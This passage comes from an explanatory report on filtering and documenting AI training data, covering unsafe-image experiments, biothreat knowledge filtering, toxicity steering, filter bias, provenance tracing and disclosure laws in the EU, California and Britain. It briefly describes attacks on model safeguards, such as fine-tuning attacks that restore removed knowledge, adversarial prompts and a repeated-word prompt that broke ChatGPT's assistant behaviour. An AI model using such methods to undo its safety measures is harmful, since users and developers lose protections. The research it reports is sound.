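Repetition complicates this comparison. Every model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 images per step, or 25.6 million images in all. That is about three passes through the full dataset but 26 through the dataset of one million, so the second model trained on each unsafe image far more often. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the unsafe share, the team trained another model for twice as long on data with a 0.6% unsafe share. Its rate hardly changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. This suggests that the share matters more than total exposure, but it is a single training run at a low share, and repetition could still matter at 9.6%.

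Chance also affects these rates. When the team trained the 0% and 1.2% models with five random seeds each, the average rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% for the clean models and from 21.6% to 22.0% for the 1.2% models. (The first row of the published table of these runs repeats the first column, probably because of a copying error, but leaving it out doesn't change the ranges.) The unsafe images do raise the rate, but the result from a single clean model can be several points off.

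Some kinds of unsafe training image affected the output much more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but raising the unsafe share from 0 to 9.6% increased weapon pictures in the output by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images and increased by 2.4 points. Output showing hate or self-harm didn't rise steadily with the unsafe share. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to draw nudity or wounds convincingly, while hate depends more on the meaning of a scene.

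Filtering caused no measurable loss of quality. The model trained on filtered data scored 28.1 on FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), and the model trained on the original data scored 27.9. The two models' images matched their captions equally well. But the filter removed only 1.2% of the training images, so a large loss would have been surprising.

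### Unsafe pictures from a clean dataset

The clean model still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. Its developers had trained it separately on web data, and the team had left it unchanged. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%.

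The current version adds tests and attributes more of the problem to the image generator itself. In one test, the team kept only the images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the clean dataset but lowered the rate only to 13.6%, so images that LlavaGuard had missed can't explain most of the problem.

The main training images were synthetic, made with the image generators FLUX and Midjourney, so the team also trained a model on 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had rated safe. This model produced unsafe output at a higher rate, 23.1%, which shows that such output isn't limited to models trained on synthetic images. But the team didn't vary the share of unsafe images among the real photographs, so it is unclear whether contamination has the same effect with them.

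The team also looked for the unsafe content in the encoder's output. It calculated the average difference between the encoder's vectors for 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, then removed that component during image generation. The unsafe rate was 16.8% with the component removed and 15.6% with it left in, a difference within the margin of error. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine elements it learned from safe pictures into unsafe scenes, much as Thiel argued about Stable Diffusion.

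That explanation is plausible, but the encoder may still play a large part. Removing one component tests only the simplest way the encoder could carry unsafe meaning, and replacing the encoder helped more than any filter. The four classifiers rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the clean model's pictures as unsafe, so the measured size of the problem also depends on the classifier. Some of these ratings may be false alarms, because adversarial prompts can easily produce borderline pictures.

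Later training can undo part of what filtering achieves. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers rated as safe. The clean model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and that of the most contaminated large model rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. The clean model was still safer, but by a smaller margin. They suspect the rates rose because the fine-tuned models draw more realistic pictures, which the classifier is more likely to flag.

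### Filtering knowledge out of language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a language model from learning about biological threats. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which judged the whole text. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

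The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed every document the term list flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

The team measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a second test in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

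O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge when trained on 300 million tokens of the missing material for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. This suppressed medical ability as much as document filtering did and damaged other abilities less. The effect grew with model size. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting computing power 7,000-fold would have.

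These results may not apply to abusive or sexual text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well against precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it with safer context and added examples of refusals. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models by fine-tuning, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues also conclude in their review that filtering can build lasting safeguards against knowledge of whole scientific fields, but not against toxicity.

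Filtering may reduce how often a model produces toxic text by accident, even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text. They were also the worst at recognizing toxicity, and filtering lowered scores on most kinds of question answering.

Some researchers keep the harmful text but change how the model learns from it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) tested several methods, including one in which the model learns to predict text given a score for how acceptable the text is. A user can then ask for text with a good score. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead describes a way to make the dataset less toxic while largely preserving its meaning.

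### Toxic data that makes a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for leaving some toxic text in. They trained models with about one billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25% and kept the amount of C4 text constant. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the output with the Perspective API. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a test set of hateful and harmless statements about minorities.

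| Method applied after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic data made the uncorrected model more toxic but every corrected version less toxic. Steering, which shifts the model's internal values away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text, produced the largest gains. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With weak steering, it predicted ordinary text almost as well as the uncorrected model and was less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering.

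Li and colleagues think that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing one disturbs the others. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *v* is the direction, of length 1, that represents a concept inside the model. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all others, and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, entanglement fell as a rare pattern became more common. In the larger models, the team measured how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal values. The 4chan data raised their average accuracy by only about one percentage point, although more of them became highly accurate.

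The benefit was greatest at around 10% 4chan text and then shrank. That is far more toxic text than most filtered web datasets contain, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. The models were also small. O'Brien and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because a model may need examples of rudeness to learn to avoid it but can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without having learned how. The finding also doesn't justify keeping illegal images, which developers have to remove whatever their effect on the model.

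### Harmless text and images that filters remove

Word lists remove some groups' writing far more often than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the audit of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, reports removal rates of 42% for African American English and 32% for English associated with Hispanic Americans. After filtering, 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English. The removal rates imply a share of about 0.11% before filtering, so the list made an existing shortage worse.

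The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed pages and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Most of these removals were therefore correct, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. They advise against using such lists on web data.

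Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 among sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for people described as cisgender, and 61.4% of those about women, compared with 47.3% for men. The rates for web text in general would be much lower. The list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for transgender people, so the bias depends on which words a list contains.

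The two annotators in that study would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. This figure is weaker evidence against filters than it seems, because both annotators were students and the sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on. The annotators also judged single sentences, while a developer usually removes or keeps a whole page.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxification made models worse at continuing text in African American English, and that stronger detoxification increased the effect. The methods included further training on non-toxic text and changes to how the model chooses words. Filtering before training could cause the same problem if it relies on the same biased toxicity classifiers, but the experiments didn't test that.

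Filtering training images can also change how a model depicts people. OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men. The filter had reduced the number of captions with the word "woman" by 14% and those with "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexual contexts more often than men and that the classifier might also be biased.

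OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image counts four times. The classifier was deliberately weak, so it would recognize broad groups of images that had become rarer without learning to reproduce the filter. With these weights, the changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% each.

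For the next model, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for graphic sexual images and hateful symbols, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more pictures of women in the training data, but OpenAI then relied more on safeguards outside the training data, such as a classifier that checks generated images.

### Filtered models and degenerate prompts

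Hardly any of these experiments used a degenerate prompt. Friedrich and colleagues report no test with a blank caption, and their 1% rate for safe prompts is a poor substitute because a safe caption, unlike a blank one, steers the model towards a harmless subject.

Filtering reduced but did not eliminate unsafe pictures from adversarial prompts. Those results are more relevant to requests that hint at forbidden content, as Mindgard's apparently did. Vague but harmless prompts fall between those extremes. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures for them, including one about a picnic in a park, even though the company had filtered the training data. OpenAI responded by detecting these pictures and steering the generator away from them on a second attempt.

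For text, the best evidence comes from Gehman and colleagues, who made GPT-2's unprompted output less toxic by training it further on non-toxic web pages. Their corpus had only about 150,000 documents, split between toxic and non-toxic text, and the model had already been trained on unfiltered data. The result shows that cleaner data helps with empty prompts, but a model trained on filtered text from the start could behave differently.

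The *Deep Ignorance* models should be at least as safe with an empty prompt as with a question, because their main weakness is dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This applies only to the biology material the filter removed. The models may produce as much pornography or abuse as other models trained on the same web text.

Li and colleagues' approach could be riskier with degenerate prompts. The 4chan data made the uncorrected model more toxic, so the approach depends on the correction still working when the prompt is empty or strange. Repeating a word made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant, and a correction learned through fine-tuning might fail in the same way. Steering might be more reliable, since the software applies it at every token whatever the prompt. Methods that label text by quality have a related weakness, because the model may write either kind if the prompt lacks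 the label for good text.

None of these studies tested filtering against repeated words or glitch tokens. Filtering should reduce the harmful passages that a model can reproduce after a repeated word, since a model can't memorize text it never trained on. Filtering won't remove spam phrases from a vocabulary that the developer built before cleaning the data.

Friedrich and colleagues have released their seven models to researchers, who could run the missing test by generating 1,000 pictures from each with a blank caption. If blank captions reproduce the mix of the training data, the models trained on 9.6% unsafe images should produce nearly 100 unsafe pictures each, and the classifier should flag the clean model's pictures only by mistake.

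## Documenting what a training set contains

Documentation can let outsiders audit a training set, help them trace a strange output to its source, and warn people who are thinking of reusing the data, but it can't remove spam or other harmful material. How useful it is depends on the level of detail, which ranges from a full public copy of the training data to two sentences on a web page.

### The questions in a datasheet

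Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet is a list of questions that a dataset's makers should read before collecting data and answer afterwards. The questions start with the reasons for making the dataset, then turn to its contents.

Several documentation questions concern harmful material. One is whether the dataset contains anything that might be offensive, insulting or threatening "if viewed directly". Another is whether the dataset is self-contained or relies on outside resources such as websites. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of links, so the images can change or disappear after its makers have described them. The makers should also state whether the data relates to people.

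A developer can truthfully answer a datasheet's question about offensive content without measuring anything. In the datasheet for Gopher's training data, part of *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind wrote that the data probably contained offensive material because such material is common on the web and perhaps in old books. The company had removed web pages that a safe-search tool flagged as adult, but it deliberately kept other toxic text. It reasoned that some applications need a model that can recognize such text, and that filtering can introduce new biases against marginalized groups. The answer gives no figure, although the same paper reports elsewhere that 0.8% of the training text scored as toxic.

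*DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a large public collection of web text, is similarly vague. According to its datasheet, it is "highly plausible" that the raw collection contains upsetting content, and the makers hope other researchers will use it to develop better filters. They applied blocklists to a processed version but warn that harmful pages may have got through. A developer can't tell from this whether to expect one harmful page in 20 or one in 2,000.

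Nobody can answer the question by hand for millions of images. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) proposes using CLIP, tuned on a dataset of moral judgments, to pick out images that may be inappropriate, and tests this on two widely used image collections, ImageNet and OpenImages. Schramowski and colleagues later checked Stable Diffusion's pictures with the Q16 classifier, which is named after the question's number. The paper concedes that the idea is arguably circular. CLIP itself learned from web images, so it may have absorbed some of the associations an auditor would want it to flag.

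### Tracing an output through an open corpus

Publishing the data allows a much more direct check. The Allen Institute for AI published *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens that it used to train an early model, OLMo-1B, and later published the data for Olmo 3. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that compares a model's output with the trillions of tokens it trained on.

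The tool uses a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every ending of a corpus, which Lee and colleagues used to find duplicates. To look up a phrase, the software checks whether it belongs before or after the middle of the list, discards the other half, and repeats the process on what remains. For three trillion endings, this takes about 42 steps. The software finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks these documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

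Suppose an Olmo model writes a hateful paragraph after an empty prompt. If the whole paragraph matches a single forum post, the model almost certainly copied it, and the user can read the post and count its duplicates. If only short, common phrases match, the paragraph is more likely to be new, although a lightly edited copy would produce similar matches.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On passages of more than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than the other method's. This measure gives 1 when the true source comes first in the results, 0.5 when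 it comes second, and so on. Matches to spam that changes only the names and products would probably break up in the same way.

A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the words from that document, since the same words may occur in thousands of others. If the output is a new sample from the learned distribution, it has no single source. An open corpus is still useful in that case, because anyone can run a classifier over it, measure the unsafe share, and compare that with how often the base model produces harmful output from an empty prompt.

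### What the gpt-oss model card can settle

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pretraining data in one sentence, as a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. A second sentence explains that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The card doesn't name any datasets or websites, or state how much text OpenAI removed.

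Other details in the card are more useful. The models' knowledge cutoff is June 2024, so a passage that first appeared in 2025 is unlikely to be a copy from the pretraining data. The card also confirms that their vocabulary extends GPT-4o's, which explains why the models have single tokens for Chinese lottery slogans. It doesn't show whether the slogans in the training data came from adult sites, spam-filled news pages or a programmer's blocklist, so Finke had to look for clues in the model's weights.

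| Question about a strange output | Olmo, with open data | gpt-oss, with its model card |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model copy it word for word? | A search of the training data usually settles this | Outsiders can search only other collections of web text |
| Which page did it come from? | The search shows this if the passage is distinctive | Unknown |
| How common was such material in the data? | Anyone can measure it with a classifier | Unknown |
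| Did the developer try to filter it out? | The filtering code is public | Known only for biosecurity |
| Did a hint in the prompt cause it? | Requires tests with different prompts | Requires tests with different prompts |

The last row is the same for both because no description of the training data can show what a prompt did. For Mindgard's violent pictures, a full list of OpenAI's training images could confirm or refute the claim that one of them showed a real victim, but not whether the chat model had invented the scene before the image generator drew it.

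### Disclosure rules in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content by the time a model goes on the EU market. They must use an official form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". Developers that scrape the web must list the sites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers can give less detail about licensed data, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains.

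The part of the form most relevant to harmful material is the description of the measures the developer took to detect and remove illegal content. A list of the largest sources would help less, because pages with pornography or spam can be scattered over many small sites, and some of the abuse images that Thiel's team found came from mainstream sites.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale reprinted on Mondaq. The Commission won't check summaries against the training data, but it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel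 of independent experts.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a developer's public summary has to cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. Harmful content is not one of the 12. A developer would presumably mention filtering out pornography under cleaning, but wouldn't have to disclose leaving it in. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

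OpenAI has published a training data summary for California that covers its systems together. It names broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and adds almost nothing to the gpt-oss card.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it on 4 March 2026, having found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, and xAI's constitutional claims will remain open whichever way the court rules.

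### Why most auditors can't look for abuse images

Documenting illegal images is harder, because an auditor can commit a crime by checking for them. In Britain, it is illegal to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. A researcher who downloads a suspect file from a dataset may break the law, and so may a tester whose prompt causes a model to generate such an image.

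Testing an image generator with degenerate prompts can produce illegal images. In LAION-5B, about one image in 1.8 million was suspected CSAM. If a generator reproduced that share exactly, a tester who generated a million images from a blank caption would have a 43% chance of creating at least one illegal image. Real generators may produce such images at a much higher or lower rate, and the tester can't know the rate in advance.

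A few authorized bodies therefore do this work. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) describes the Internet Watch Foundation as one of the few organizations licensed to search for such material online. These bodies can turn the files they find into hashes, which developers can compare with their own data without seeing a picture. British police keep a similar database of millions of known files. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), border officers can check a phone against this database in about 15 seconds. The software alerts them to a match without showing them the image.

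Hash matching may also keep some known files out of new datasets if sites catch them before a crawler reaches them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, has extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services.

The British government has also tried to make it legal to test models. Its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, acknowledges that companies can't check whether their safeguards work without significant legal risk. The proposed "technology testing defence" would let people authorized by a minister test whether a system can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, subject to conditions and possibly fees. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers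 and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but the defense doesn't protect anyone automatically. The Act provides only a power to make regulations. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations, and the minister then has to authorize each tester. Until that happens, testers face the same legal risk as before. Other parts of the Act have also been slow to take effect. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. The Act also creates an offense of possessing an AI model adapted to produce CSAM, and the Scottish version was still not in force in the August text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

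The defense may also not cover auditors of training data. The memorandum defines testing as investigating what a technology can create or was made to create. Searching a dataset for illegal files doesn't clearly fit that definition, so an auditor repeating Thiel's work in Britain would probably still need hash lists and an authorized partner.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies object mainly that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI argued in its lawsuit that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

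California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group, adds that xAI obtained much of the material from other people. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, argues in a brief summarized in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require companies to disclose accurate facts about a commercial product.

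Trade secrecy is a reasonable argument against publishing a detailed list of sources, since a company may have spent heavily on finding good ones. It is a much weaker argument against publishing information about harmful material. A developer could publish the share of documents that a classifier flagged before and after filtering without revealing where to find good data. These figures would be more useful than a list of websites to someone investigating a strange output. The developer would also have to name the classifier and its threshold, because the four classifiers that Friedrich and colleagues compared gave very different figures for the same images.

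Another objection is that documentation can guide people to harmful material. LAION faced this problem when it cleaned LAION-5B, so it hid the illegal links among many other deletions. Developers can also report counts instead of addresses, or give the full data only to vetted auditors. The danger is smaller with ordinary hateful or pornographic text, since most of it is already easy to find on the web.

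Critics from the other side say that the summaries are too coarse to check. As Popular AI points out, an illustrator who reads one may learn where and when a developer collected its data, but not whether it included a particular drawing. Someone tracing the source of a vile paragraph has the same problem. The Commission answers that its form sets a minimum and that developers may add more. Regulators can also hold a company to what it publishes. If a developer declared that it had removed all adult text and its model then recited a pornographic story, an outsider would have grounds for a complaint.

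Without access to the data, however, it is hard to show that a summary is incomplete. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta told the plaintiffs in a copyright case that it had trained its AI on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful". Unlike those plaintiffs, most readers of a training-data summary have no court to help them press for more.

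### Whether documentation changes what developers do

Disclosure laws have changed what some developers publish. OpenAI has posted its training data summary for California, and CAIDP lists Anthropic among the other companies working to comply. But a developer can write such a summary without changing how it collects or filters its data.

A warning doesn't stop people from using a dataset. LAION advised caution with LAION-5B, but Stable Diffusion's developers still trained on parts of it. LAION's safety scores were more useful in practice, since developers could filter by them and Thiel used them to decide where to search.
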